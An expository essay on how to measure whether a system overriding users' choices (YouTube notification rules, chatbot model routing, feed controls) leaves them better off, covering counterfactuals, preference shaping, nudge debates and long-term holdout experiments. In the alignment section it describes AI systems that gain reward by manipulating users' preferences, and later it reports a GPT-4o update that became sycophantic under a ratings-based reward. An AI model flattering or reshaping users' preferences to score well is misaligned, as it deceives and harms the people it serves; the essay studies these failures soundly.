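# Measuring whether overriding users' choices made them better off

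## What it means to say that overriding a choice helped

Recommender systems (the software that picks what a feed, shop or video site shows next), phone apps and AI assistants all take instructions from users. A user rejects a video, sets how many alerts to receive, or picks a model from a menu. Sometimes the system does something else, and the company that runs it says users are better off as a result. This empirical claim is hard to check, partly for ordinary statistical reasons and partly because it often assumes that the signals companies use to judge whether users are satisfied can't be trusted.

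### Overrides and their neighbours

An override is a system's decision to give a user something other than what the user chose, asked for or set. If the system does give the user that, it has honoured the choice. Recommendations and defaults are not overrides, because a user can ignore a recommendation, and a default applies when the user has not chosen anything. After a refusal, the user knows the request has failed and can try elsewhere, whereas an override delivers something different, sometimes without notice.

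Anthropic's 2026 help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, describes both an override and a refusal. When automated checks flag a request to the chatbot Claude as possible offensive hacking, for example, a less capable model overrides the user's choice by answering in place of the one they picked, and the user is notified. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, which is a refusal. Anthropic gives the risk of misuse as its reason and doesn't claim that either response is for the user's own good.

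YouTube's handling of notifications is a case that does involve the user's good. Subscribers choose how many alerts they get from each channel, and Google's *Manage YouTube notifications* tells those who want an alert for every upload to turn on all notifications. Since April 2026, however, YouTube has withheld lock-screen alerts from subscribers who chose "All" but have watched nothing from the channel for about a month and have ignored its recent alerts, as PPC Land reported in *YouTube stops push notifications for inactive subscribers in new rollout*. These alerts still go to an inbox inside the app, and watching any of the channel's content restarts the lock-screen alerts. The premise, according to 9to5Google's *YouTube test might not send you channel notifications*, is that viewers often opt in to everything and then forget to update the setting.

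Feeds are another example. In Mozilla's 2022 audit, *Does this button work?*, volunteers rejected videos on YouTube and Mozilla counted how often similar ones came back. The "Don't recommend channel" button prevented 43% of the unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. It is unclear whether YouTube meant to override these rejections or had built weak controls, but the user gets the same feed either way. For its chatbot, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected".

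Paternalism is a related concept in philosophy. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's analysis, one party acts paternalistically when it interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without consent, and only because it believes this will improve the other's welfare. Companies will often have other motives too. YouTube, for example, promised creators that their reach would improve. The definition of an override therefore leaves out motive, and a company that acts for its own reach or revenue can still be right that its users gained.

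### The comparison inside the claim

An override helped a user if it left them better off than honouring their choice would have. Statisticians call the results of these two possibilities potential outcomes. Y(1) is a score for how well things go for the user on some occasion if the system overrides the choice, and Y(0) is the score if it honours the choice. The welfare claim is that Y(1) is higher than Y(0), but only one of them can be observed. The other is the counterfactual. For example, if the system overrode a subscriber's choice by keeping her phone silent on Tuesday, we can observe Y(1) for that day, but no further data about her Tuesday will give us Y(0).

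Picking the wrong counterfactual is easy. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) proposes that apps that suggest places to go should hold back a suggestion unless it passes a test. One test is whether the outing is likely to be worth its travel cost, which amounts to a comparison with staying at home. The other limits regret, which the paper introduces as how far a suggestion falls short of what the user would have chosen alone. But the paper's formula compares the suggestion with the best activity available, which the user might never have found.

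The result depends on which of these baselines is used. In an invented example, a user picks a café worth 4 points to her, but an app sends her to a restaurant worth 3. Staying at home is worth 0 and the best place in town is worth 7. The restaurant is 3 points better than home and 4 points worse than the best place, but whether the override helped her depends on how the restaurant compares with the café, and it is a point worse. If the restaurant had been worth 5, the override would have helped her by a point, but her regret under the formula would still be 2.

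Uğurel and Yabe accept that nobody can observe the counterfactual in real settings, so they use simulated travellers, for whom a program can compute every outcome. The results are exact, but they describe travellers whose preferences the researchers specified. For real users, researchers can at best estimate an average effect.

The average has to be over the right occasions. Whenever the system would have given the user what she chose anyway, Y(1) and Y(0) coincide and the difference is zero by construction. Those occasions carry no information about whether overriding helps. The quantity wanted is the average difference among the cases in which system and user disagreed, the effect on the overridden:

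E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1]

Here E stands for an average, and D = 1 marks the cases of disagreement.

Suppose an override occurs in 5% of sessions and raises the average score in those sessions by 0.2 points. The average across all sessions then rises by only 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 points. A company that looks only at the overall average may conclude that the override does nothing, even though it helps a few people considerably. Harm can be missed in the same way, because an override that lowers scores in those sessions by 0.2 points lowers the overall average by a barely visible 0.01.

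Dilution also means that experiments need more sessions. By a common rule of thumb, the number of sessions needed in each of the two groups is about 16 times the variance of the score, divided by the square of the difference sought. If the standard deviation is 1 point, detecting a difference of 0.01 takes 160,000 sessions per group. Detecting a difference of 0.2 among only the sessions with a disagreement takes 400 of them per group, and since one session in twenty involves a disagreement, collecting those 400 takes about 8,000 sessions. To use this smaller sample, the company must also record the sessions in which its system would have overridden the user but did not.

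### Confounding, randomisation and selection

Comparing subscribers whose alerts YouTube stopped with subscribers whose alerts it kept would give a biased estimate of the effect. YouTube stops alerts for people who have lost interest in a channel, and such people will watch less of it with or without alerts. This problem is called confounding, which occurs when something that influences whom the system overrides also influences how those people fare. An analyst can adjust for past viewing and other recorded causes, but not for unrecorded ones.

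Randomisation also accounts for the unrecorded causes. Each time the system would override a choice, a coin flip decides whether it does. Apart from the override, the two groups then differ only by chance, and these differences tend to shrink as the groups grow. The difference between the groups' average scores estimates the average effect on the overridden users. An average effect of 0.2 could mean that every user gains 0.2, or that four in five gain 0.5 while the fifth loses 1. Randomisation cannot distinguish these cases, because nobody sees both outcomes for the same user.

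Selection bias comes from who ends up in the data. If the users most annoyed by an override delete the app, a survey inside the app a month later will reach a more contented group, even if the override was assigned at random. A milder form affects whom the results apply to. Mozilla ran a randomised experiment among volunteers who had installed its RegretsReporter tool. Its comparison of the buttons can be sound for those volunteers and still give the wrong percentages for people who would never have signed up.

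### Why clicks, time spent and quick ratings cannot settle it

A well-run experiment establishes that the override changed a score, but not that a higher score means the user is better off. The scores companies have in abundance are clicks, time spent and ratings given on the spot. Meta (2022) reported that a system for selecting Instagram notifications substantially cut their volume with no decline in engagement, and listed improved user experience among the benefits. User experience may well have improved, but the engagement figure does not show that. In the mathematical model of *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), the policy that maximises engagement serves users badly, and another policy serves them substantially better with only a tiny loss of engagement. If real platforms resemble the model, users could become much better or worse off while engagement stays flat.

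Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain why this is more than measurement noise. A party guest might empty a bowl of crisps while hoping that somebody will take it away. The host could conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl. Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a deliberate self. With probability p, the current item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. The deliberate self gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, which happens after any given item with probability 1 − q. Each item also takes up time that would have been worth W to the deliberate self elsewhere. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate self's preferences as the user's real ones.

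The user then consumes an average of 1/(1 − q) items that she values, followed by p/(1 − p) more that she consumes only because her impulsive self keeps going. To illustrate with made-up numbers, let v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9. With p = 0.5, she consumes on average 10 items that she values and 1 that she does not, for a net benefit of 15 − 11 = 4. If the platform makes its content more gripping and p rises to 0.8, the average session grows from 11 items to 14 and her net benefit falls to 1. If the platform instead makes its content richer, so that p stays at 0.5 but she consumes 13 items that she values rather than 10, the average session also grows to 14 items, but her net benefit rises to 5.5.

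A flawless randomised test would show the same increase in session length for both changes. If the platform then raises p to 0.9, a session would run to 19 items and leave her 4 points worse off than if she hadn't visited, so her deliberate self would stop visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

The usual reason for overriding a choice is that the user made it in haste, from habit or from forgetfulness, and does not really want what she chose. A rating she gives on the spot is open to the same doubt, because she is probably still in the same state of mind. For this reason, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, favour informed and perhaps retrospective judgements. They point out that many people watch more television than they later endorse, and suggest showing users a summary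 of their past month on a platform and giving them time to reflect before asking how happy they are with it.

### When the user's objection stops counting

Ordinarily, users who dislike what a system did can complain, undo it or leave, and the company treats this as a sign of a mistake. But a company that overrides users' choices on the premise that those choices are misleading can dismiss these reactions too, by attributing them to the same impulsive self. If it still counts acceptance as evidence that overriding helped, nothing users do could show that it was wrong.

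YouTube's evidence shows the problem on a small scale. In the statement that Social Media Today quotes, the company reported that fewer people turned off notifications, whether for single channels or altogether. But its premise was that people forget about their settings. If they do, leaving notifications on is weak evidence that they are content, since people whose phones buzz less have fewer reasons to open the settings menu. The count also leaves out subscribers who wanted every alert and missed an upload. YouTube may still be right about most people who have ignored a channel for a month, but it could check more directly by asking them whether they still want "All".

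Calling a choice mistaken requires a standard other than the choice itself. In *Nudge*, which argues for gently steering people towards better decisions, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the person's own preferences, corrected for errors. The essay *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* objects that people often have no stable preferences to correct, and instead form them when they face the choice. A company that discounts its users' objections should at least state beforehand which result would count as evidence that the override didn't help.

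Researchers and companies have several ways of getting such a result. In a long-term holdout, they withhold a feature from a random group of users for months or years so that slow effects can appear. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) reports that when Facebook sent some users only a few notifications, their usage took a year to recover and end up higher. Other experiments randomise whether the system honours the user's choice when the system and the user disagree. In regret reports, people say they now wish something had gone differently. In delayed endorsement surveys, people say later whether they approve of what the system did. Analysts can also use logs of a system's past decisions to estimate how users would have fared under different ones.

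An override may itself produce the approval that seems to justify it. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, tests a nudge by people's own judgement. He finds the test straightforward where people had clear preferences beforehand and the nudge helped them get what they wanted, but ambiguous where their later preferences depend on the nudge. Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* describes people who end up "happy and possibly grateful" for a nudge that they did not want in advance. A subscriber who now says she prefers the quiet phone may have escaped a nuisance, or she may have stopped caring about a channel she used to love. Her survey answer would be the same either way, so a measured gain can mix real benefit with a change in the standard she judges by.

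## Which preferences should judge an override that may have changed them

The subscriber who asked for every alert but received few may say in a survey a month later that she is content. Her answer would combine any real benefit with any change in what she wants. Simple algebra separates the two.

### Splitting the measured gain

Let x1 be the outcome with the override and x0 the outcome if YouTube had honoured her choice. Let s1 be the standard of judgement she holds after living with the override, and s0 the standard she would have held on the same date without it. V(x; s) is the score of outcome x by standard s. If a company randomises the override and surveys everyone a month later, the overridden group answers by s1 and the other group by s0. The difference between the groups therefore estimates the average of V(x1; s1) − V(x0; s0). Adding and subtracting V(x1; s0) splits this measured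 gain in two:

V(x1; s1) − V(x0; s0) = [V(x1; s0) − V(x0; s0)] + [V(x1; s1) − V(x1; s0)]

The bracket that contains only s0 is the benefit by the unshaped standard. The other bracket keeps the outcome fixed and isolates the change of standard, which is the contribution of preference shaping. Here are some invented scores for the subscriber:

| | Scored by s0 (she still follows the channel keenly) | Scored by s1 (she has lost interest in it) |
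|---|---|---|
| Every alert arrives (x0) | 6 | 4 |
| The phone stays quiet (x1) | 5 | 7 |

The survey shows a gain of 7 − 6 = 1 point. She lost a point (5 − 6) by the standard she would have held without the override, and her change of standard added two (7 − 5). She gained three points (7 − 4) by her new standard, because alerts from a channel she no longer cares about would annoy her.

A larger experiment would only estimate the +1 more precisely. Its surveys provide the 6 and the 7. Nobody in it lives with the override while still judging by a standard the override hasn't changed, so the 5 has to come from another question or group, and so does the 4.

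Even with all four scores, the gain can be split in more than one way. Adding and subtracting V(x0; s1) instead gives a benefit of 3 and a change of standard of −2 (4 − 6), because the alerts score lower by her new standard. Both +2 and −2 are therefore correct answers to how much of the gain came from preference shaping.

The measured gain is also valid only if a score means the same by both standards. Suppose the overridden users simply start giving everything 3 points less. The quiet phone's 7 becomes a 4 and the alerts' 4 becomes a 1, so the survey now shows a loss of 2 points, although the quiet phone still beats the alerts by 3 by the new standard. This change in how people use the scale distorts comparisons across columns of the table but not comparisons within a column.

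The system also helped shape s0, so s0 is not necessarily what the subscriber really wants. Kanwal and Tran (2026) remark in *Constructive Alignment* that a weekend of YouTube recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan. If that is how she came to want every alert, s0 is "unshaped" only in that this particular override did not shape it. Taking away something the system led her to crave will count as a loss by s0, even if she would have been happy never to have started. Her preferences from before she joined YouTube can't serve as the standard either, because she had no opinion about the channel then. A survey from the day she chose "All" records an earlier standard than s0, since her tastes would have drifted over the following month even without the override.

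### Eight answers to the question of whose evaluation counts

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies the same problem for AI systems that act repeatedly on one person. In its opening example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget all that and order fast food. Whichever instruction the assistant follows, it must disregard the other. In a second version, the assistant has learned that Alice is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about her health than when it encourages her. She ends up sincerely satisfied with habits that might have horrified her at the start.

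The model extends the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step to collect reward. At each step the world is in some state and the person is in some cognitive state θ, which includes everything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's action can change both states. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which scores every possible step, including steps taken while the person is in a different cognitive state. θ plays the same role here as s in the identity above.

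In Carroll and colleagues' simplest example, Bob starts in a natural state. He gives 10 points to a step in which the system leaves him alone and −100 to a step in which it shows him conspiracy theories. One such step turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 to more of the same and −100 to being left alone. If each step gets the score Bob gives it at the time, showing him conspiracy theories for two steps totals −100 + 100 = 0, against 20 for leaving him alone. Over three steps it totals 100, against 30. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible switch between them. If the changed person would keep giving higher average scores, then a system that plans far enough ahead will always score higher by changing them.

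A longer evaluation is therefore not a reliable safeguard. It exposes clickbait, which pleases users immediately but later makes them lose trust in the system. In Bob's case, though, the extra step makes the manipulation look like a success.

One more example is needed for what follows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if his assistant motivates him to become one, he will find that he dislikes the life. Carroll and colleagues use cases like these to compare eight notions of alignment:

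| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | At each step, the person as they are at that step | Over three or more steps, it favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person at the end, for every step | A single step is enough to make manipulating Bob worthwhile |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, for every step | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one; Derek becomes an unhappy poet |
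| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each step if the system had done nothing | It gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and Derek still becomes a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | As in real-time reward, but the system may not alter how preferences evolve | Doing nothing is often the only policy left |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the current step only | It favours clickbait |
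| Privileged reward | One standard chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every standard the person could come to hold | Doing nothing is often the only policy that none of them rates as harmful |

ParetoUD stands for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. A policy qualifies if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every reachable standard, and if no other such policy is better by one standard without being worse by another.

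Evaluations of overrides fail in the same ways. A company that keeps whichever overrides raise users' satisfaction from moment to moment is pursuing something close to real-time reward, as Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained on engagement already do. If the company instead asks people at the end to judge the whole period, it moves towards final reward, which rewards influence even more freely because people's earlier preferences don't count. Scoring both outcomes by s0 resembles natural shifts reward, with honouring the choice treated as doing nothing, and gives −1 for the subscriber. The override also fails the test of unambiguous desirability, because it would need to score zero or better by both standards and does so only by s1. If an override passed, there would be no need to settle which standard to use, but Carroll and colleagues expect few policies to pass where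 standards disagree sharply.

They doubt that any formula could do better in every case. Suppose Diana is on her sofa scrolling through bad news, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, but she doesn't want it to. Once she has exercised, she feels energised and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would side with Diana as she is after exercising, but with Bob as he was before the conspiracy theories. Yet the two cases have identical numbers, actions and transitions. Any rule based only on those must treat Diana and Bob alike, so it will get one of them wrong.

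This argument leaves open whether there is a right answer about Diana and Bob. It shows only that the answer may depend on facts the scores leave out, such as whether the system deceived anyone. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the example relies partly on an incomplete description, though they doubt that anyone could write down everything relevant. They also point out that people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should take priority. Still, a survey could produce the same four scores for a kind override as for a manipulative one.

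### Informed preferences, roles and limits on influence

One obvious option is to give priority to what the user would want if she were fully informed and made no mistakes. Researchers could try to find this out by correcting her answers for errors, or by putting her in a position where she makes none. Carroll and colleagues consider both unrealistic. Correcting for errors requires a model of which errors people make, and the perfectly informed observers in philosophical theory would have to know everything.

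*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains why such a model is hard to infer from behaviour. It cites a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations does not rule out absurd ones, such as that people consistently act against their own goals. The subscriber's behaviour also has more than one explanation, though hers are plausible. She chose "All" and then ignored the alerts for a month. She may want the alerts but have been busy, or she may not want them and have forgotten the setting. The logs are consistent with both explanations, so an analyst who reports her "informed preference" has already assumed one of them.

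Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, negotiated by the people it affects, rather than to satisfy preferences. An auditor might ask, for instance, whether the system told the user about the override and let her undo it. The answers would not depend on whether the override had changed her tastes. But they would not show that the override made her better off, because an assistant could follow every rule of its role and still leave her worse off.

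Kanwal and Tran still use preferences as the standard, but limit how a system may change them. Their condition of reflective endorsement requires the user's dissatisfaction with the whole history, judged by the preferences she holds at the end, to stay below some tolerance. Alone, this condition would have the same weakness as final reward, so they add a condition of bounded influence. It compares the user's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, and caps both the difference at any one moment and the total over time. In terms of the identity, the survey measures the outcome by s1, and the cap is meant to keep s1 close to s0 so that the change of standard cannot account for much of the gain.

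This pairing is sensible, and it requires an evaluator to measure how far preferences moved as well as how satisfied people are. But because the formula compares expected preferences, shifts in opposite directions can cancel. If an override makes half its users like a channel more and the other half like it less, the average may not change. The framework also leaves open the size of the caps, the measure of distance and the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor rather than no intervention, and they accept that a no-intervention baseline suits addiction badly, since the existing preferences are part of the problem. They offer the framework as a sketch and have not tested it on users.

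### "As judged by themselves"

Economists had argued about the same problem in nudging. Thaler and Sunstein's test in *Nudge* is whether a nudge makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Sugden's *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016) finds two tests in that phrase.

On one reading, an override should be judged by what the person would conclude with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. Sugden objects that nobody has shown that such latent preferences exist, or given an independent way of telling an error from a taste. In Thaler and Sunstein's example, what diners choose in a cafeteria depends on how it displays the food. Thaler and Sunstein want the cafeteria to display the food so that diners choose as they would without errors. But the display may also sway a diner who makes no errors, and then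 there is no settled preference for the researcher to recover. If Sugden is right, V(x0; s0) has no fixed value for better methods to find, at least where choices depend this much on presentation.

The other reading covers people who admit that they act against their own judgement. Thaler once took away a bowl of cashews that his dinner guests were devouring, and they thanked him. Sugden accepts that the guests wanted the bowl removed, but thinks such cases are much rarer than advocates of nudging suppose. Someone who ignores dietary advice can say that experts keep changing their minds, or that her fat grandparents lived long lives, without admitting to weakness of will. Sugden's claim about how common such remarks are was a conjecture unsupported by data.

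Sunstein responded with a quick online survey of about 200 people, 70% of whom agreed that they had some issue of self-control. In his reply, Sugden complains that the question counted any issue, however small, and began by telling respondents that many people believe they have one. He would rather count how many people use tools that restrain them. One British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a button that locked gamblers out of their accounts, and they locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one in 900. That low rate could mean that few gamblers think they have a problem, or that few of those who think so press the button. Sugden's suggestion points to the overrides that are easiest to evaluate. When a user asks an app to hold her to a limit, she sets the standard in advance, so evaluators don't need to reconstruct one.

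The disagreement is sharpest where people had no clear preference beforehand. Sunstein imagines Mary, who is automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan with limited cover and prefers it. If she had started in an expensive plan with generous cover, she would have preferred that one. A survey would find her content with either plan, so it cannot show which one to give her. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, reach a similar conclusion about life-changing experiences, after which people might be happy whatever they had chosen.

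Sunstein concedes that choosing between Mary's two worlds requires some direct inquiry into her welfare, but he maintains that the test can still rule out some interventions. If a redesigned cafeteria steers a diner towards salad and she dislikes it, the redesign has failed. Applied to overrides, this means that a user's later disapproval is evidence against the claim that the override made her better off, but her approval doesn't establish that it did. Approval should also count for less after an override than after a nudge, because Mary could have switched plans and didn't, while a user whose choice the system overrode may have had no way to switch.

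Sugden doubts that even the later judgement is stable. Another of Sunstein's characters, Thomas, agrees to an operation after his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, and Sunstein supposes that he will be happy with the decision. Sugden asks what happens if Thomas reads a website that stresses the risks just before the operation. He may now wish he had refused. The identity assumes that a person has one standard at a time, but Thomas has at least two, and the framing determines which he applies. The subscriber could likewise give one answer to a survey that reminds her of missed uploads and a different answer to one that mentions peace and quiet. If rewording the question reverses the result, the company has learned little about her welfare.

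### Consent that comes afterwards

Some philosophers treat a person's later approval as part of what justifies an override, not only as evidence that it helped. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) describes parents who restrict a child as betting that the child will eventually see the wisdom of the restriction, and calls this future-oriented consent. Rosemary Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) argues that a person's consent can justify interfering with them even when it comes afterwards. On this view, a delayed endorsement survey measures the justification directly. It may still be a poor guide to welfare, since people can forgive an override that left them worse off and resent one that helped.

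The standard objection to judging an override by users' later approval is that the override may have caused that approval. Sunstein himself recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother. Experiments have also found that people can come to approve of something after it is imposed on them.

Consent can count even when the interference caused it. Sunstein describes a driver, Jonathan, who liked to talk on his phone at the wheel until some vivid warnings stopped him, and who now can't imagine why anyone would do it. The warnings caused his approval, probably by making him appreciate a danger that was there all along. Whether approval should count therefore depends on how it came about, which can't be learned by asking only whether he approves.

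Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes how people play down what they cannot have without noticing that they are doing so, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. They should worry anyone who evaluates overrides, because an override puts an option out of reach, and people may come to approve of the override for that reason. For example, the subscriber who no longer hears from a channel may conclude that it was never much good.

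Elster contrasts adaptation with learning from experience. A fox that has merely adapted to grapes it can't reach should want them again once it can reach them, whereas a learned preference should last. A survey taken while the override is in force is therefore the most exposed to adaptation. What the subscriber chooses after YouTube offers her the alerts again is more informative, though not decisive, because she may keep the quiet phone out of habit. Adapted approval still has some value, because a fox that has stopped wanting the grapes is at least no longer frustrated, and a researcher who threw out all such approval would miss that relief.

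## How long-term holdout experiments separate lasting effects from immediate ones

When Facebook cut some users' notifications, their usage took a year to recover, so a two-week test would have shown only a loss. A long-term holdout can catch such slow changes. But after a year, the difference between users who have the feature and those held out combines the feature's immediate effect with any lasting effect of a year's exposure. To find out whether an override changed people, the company has to separate the two.

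### How a company builds a holdout

YouTube withholds lock-screen alerts from subscribers who have ignored a channel for a month. To run a holdout from this rule, it would have to choose accounts at random and keep them exempt throughout the experiment. Companies usually do this with a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. YouTube could join each account's ID to the experiment's name, hash the result to a number from 0 to 9,999, and exempt every account with a number below 100, or about 1% of them. Because an account gets the same number on every visit, YouTube wouldn't need to store a list, and it could assign new accounts the same way. Optimizely's *Global holdout groups*, the manual for a commercial testing tool, describes this kind of deterministic assignment.

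A holdout can cover a single feature or every launch. *Holdouts*, from the vendor Statsig, recommends covering every launch to measure their combined effect on a metric. Such a holdout typically keeps 1% to 2% of users off the new features for months and compares them with an equally large sample of users who received the features normally. According to GrowthBook, Twitter's product teams added features for half a year before measuring the combined effect. Companies want this measurement because the combined effect often differs from the sum of the gains found in separate tests. Giorgio Martini, an economist who worked at LinkedIn, describes sums that are implausibly large and a metric that never grows as much as they predict. One likely reason is that teams launch the features that score well in tests, including some that scored well by luck.

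To test whether one override made users better off, a platform needs a holdout group that goes without that override but gets every other launch. A holdout from all launches measures only their combined effect. If a platform launches thirty features and users come out ahead overall, an override among the thirty may still have hurt them.

Over a long experiment, the company's record of when the system would have overridden an exempt user can become misleading. An exempt subscriber who still gets alerts may open one, start watching the channel again and no longer meet YouTube's condition for withholding them. By the third month, the override has influenced which subscribers meet the condition, so those who meet it are no longer comparable between the two groups. A safer analysis includes each subscriber from the first time they meet the condition and keeps them in whatever they do next.

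### Why the first weeks mislead

Early results can be too high because people are keen to use something new and the keenness fades, or too low because engagement grows as people get used to the change. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, call the first effect novelty and the second primacy. Fatigue is a third pattern. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, consider a streaming service that inserts an advert between streams. People click on the adverts at first, then learn to ignore them, and some become annoyed enough to leave.

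A short-term metric can move in the opposite direction from the long-term effect. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) points out that if a search engine returns worse results, people at first search more because they have to try again, and only later give up on it.

An experiment that draws a fresh set of users each day can't detect learning, however long it runs. Everyone it measures is new to the change, so it estimates only the immediate effect. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) shows that this design is nevertheless more precise than following the same users for the same number of days, unless the company can correct for what those users did beforehand. Following the same users is less precise because repeated measurements of one person are partly redundant.

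OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, is a well-documented case of misleading early tests. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the launch, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users and saw good results in their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their patterns of use. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI relied on the users' response. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which relays reporting by the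 New York Times, adds that the version did better in tests because users came back more often.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That is probably only part of the explanation. If people return more often to a model that flatters them, six months of data on return visits could have made the update look even better. OpenAI later said that it also had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy and that its user tests lacked the right signals. The problem became clear within two days of the full release, so the harm appeared fairly quickly. The tests missed it because they didn't measure it, and a longer holdout tracking the same metrics could have missed it too.

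### Isolating the change in the users

In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) developed two experimental designs at Google to measure how users change. They studied ads blindness, in which people become less inclined to click on adverts, by tracking cookies, the small files a website uses to recognise a browser. A companion post, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explains the designs.

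Hohnhold and colleagues found it unworkable to measure lasting effects by running the existing and changed systems for months and watching whether the gap between the two groups of users grows. The change in users is often small, and the gap also moves with the season and with other updates to the system. They found it practically impossible to correct for those movements with a statistical model.

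Google's first design adds a post-period. After one group has had A for months and the other has had B, both groups get A. Neither group is now exposed to B, so any remaining difference between them lies in the users themselves. Google also gives both groups A before the experiment, to check that randomisation has produced similar groups. To test an override this way, a company would go back to honouring everyone's original choice. This would also help to separate Elster's adapted preferences from learned ones. The drawback is that the company gets no result until the treatment ends, which usually took about three months in Google's studies.

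The cookie-cookie-day comparison gives results sooner. One group of cookies gets B throughout. Each day, Google also draws a new random group from a large pool that otherwise gets A, and gives it B for that day only. Both groups get B on the same day, so the season and other updates are the same for both, but the first group has had B for weeks while the second has almost always had A.

In an invented example, version A of an app delivers every alert and version B keeps the phone quiet. On one day in the third month, the company counts how often each group opens the app and converts the count to sessions per week. The top-right figure comes from a post-period shortly afterwards.

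| | People used to A | People used to B |
|---|---|---|
| Get A today | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Get B today | 5.0 | 5.4 |

The bottom row shows the cookie-cookie-day comparison. The long-exposed group has 5.4 sessions and the new group has 5.0, so long exposure increased use by 0.4 sessions. An ordinary holdout compares the long-exposed group with people who have had A all along, and shows a gain of 0.2 (5.4 − 5.2). That gain is the sum of an immediate loss of 0.2 (5.0 − 5.2), because a quiet phone prompts fewer visits, and the increase of 0.4 from long exposure.

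The post-period gives the top row, and here it also shows a change of 0.4. The two designs can give different results, because subscribers with quiet phones may learn to check the inbox inside the app, then stop once the alerts return. The post-period might then show 5.3 sessions, a change of only 0.1. Both results would be correct, since the post-period measures how changed users behave under A and the other design measures how they behave under B.

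Sadeghi and colleagues estimate learning without the daily groups. They take the change in the treated group since its first day and subtract the change in the control group over the same time. If the treated group rises from 5.0 to 5.4 while the control group stays at 5.2, the answer is again 0.4. The subtraction removes anything that moves both groups equally, such as a holiday. But if a quiet phone reduces visits by less in December than in September, this method counts the difference as learning, whereas the cookie-cookie-day comparison does not. It was also less precise in simulations by Simionato and colleagues, where its 95% confidence intervals had an average width of 1.08, compared with 0.76 for cookie-cookie-day. Simionato and colleagues' own method, which combines groups that joined on different days, averaged 0.38.

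Google used cookie-cookie-day comparisons on ten changes to how many adverts it showed and how it ranked them. In each case, people's willingness to click moved quickly at first and then levelled off, roughly along the curve

change after time t = L(1 − e^(−kt))

where L is the eventual change and k is the speed of learning, which was about the same for all ten. To illustrate, if L is 0.5 sessions and people complete half of the remaining change each month, a three-month study will find a change of about 0.44. Fitting the curve lets a company estimate the rest, provided that the change keeps following it.

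Influenced by these studies, Google cut the number of adverts it showed on smartphones by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. A short test might have favoured more adverts, because they bring in revenue immediately, while users take longer to learn to ignore them.

### Whether the users changed for the better

Both designs can show that users have changed, but not whether the change was good for them. In the example, the 0.4 fits two explanations. Subscribers might open the app more often because they have come to enjoy it without constant interruptions, or because they have to check for uploads they no longer get notifications about, in which case the extra sessions are a nuisance.

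According to the abstract of *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), people's willingness to click depended on the quality of the adverts they had previously seen or clicked, including the quality of the pages the adverts led to. Someone who keeps landing on bad pages will probably click less, so clicking is a reasonable sign of satisfaction with search adverts. Time on a feed is a weaker sign of satisfaction, because the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model will keep scrolling through things that the deliberate self doesn't value.

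The Google measurements were also averages over whole groups. If the 0.4 combines a large rise among most subscribers with a fall among those who wanted every alert, the average hides the people the override is most likely to have hurt.

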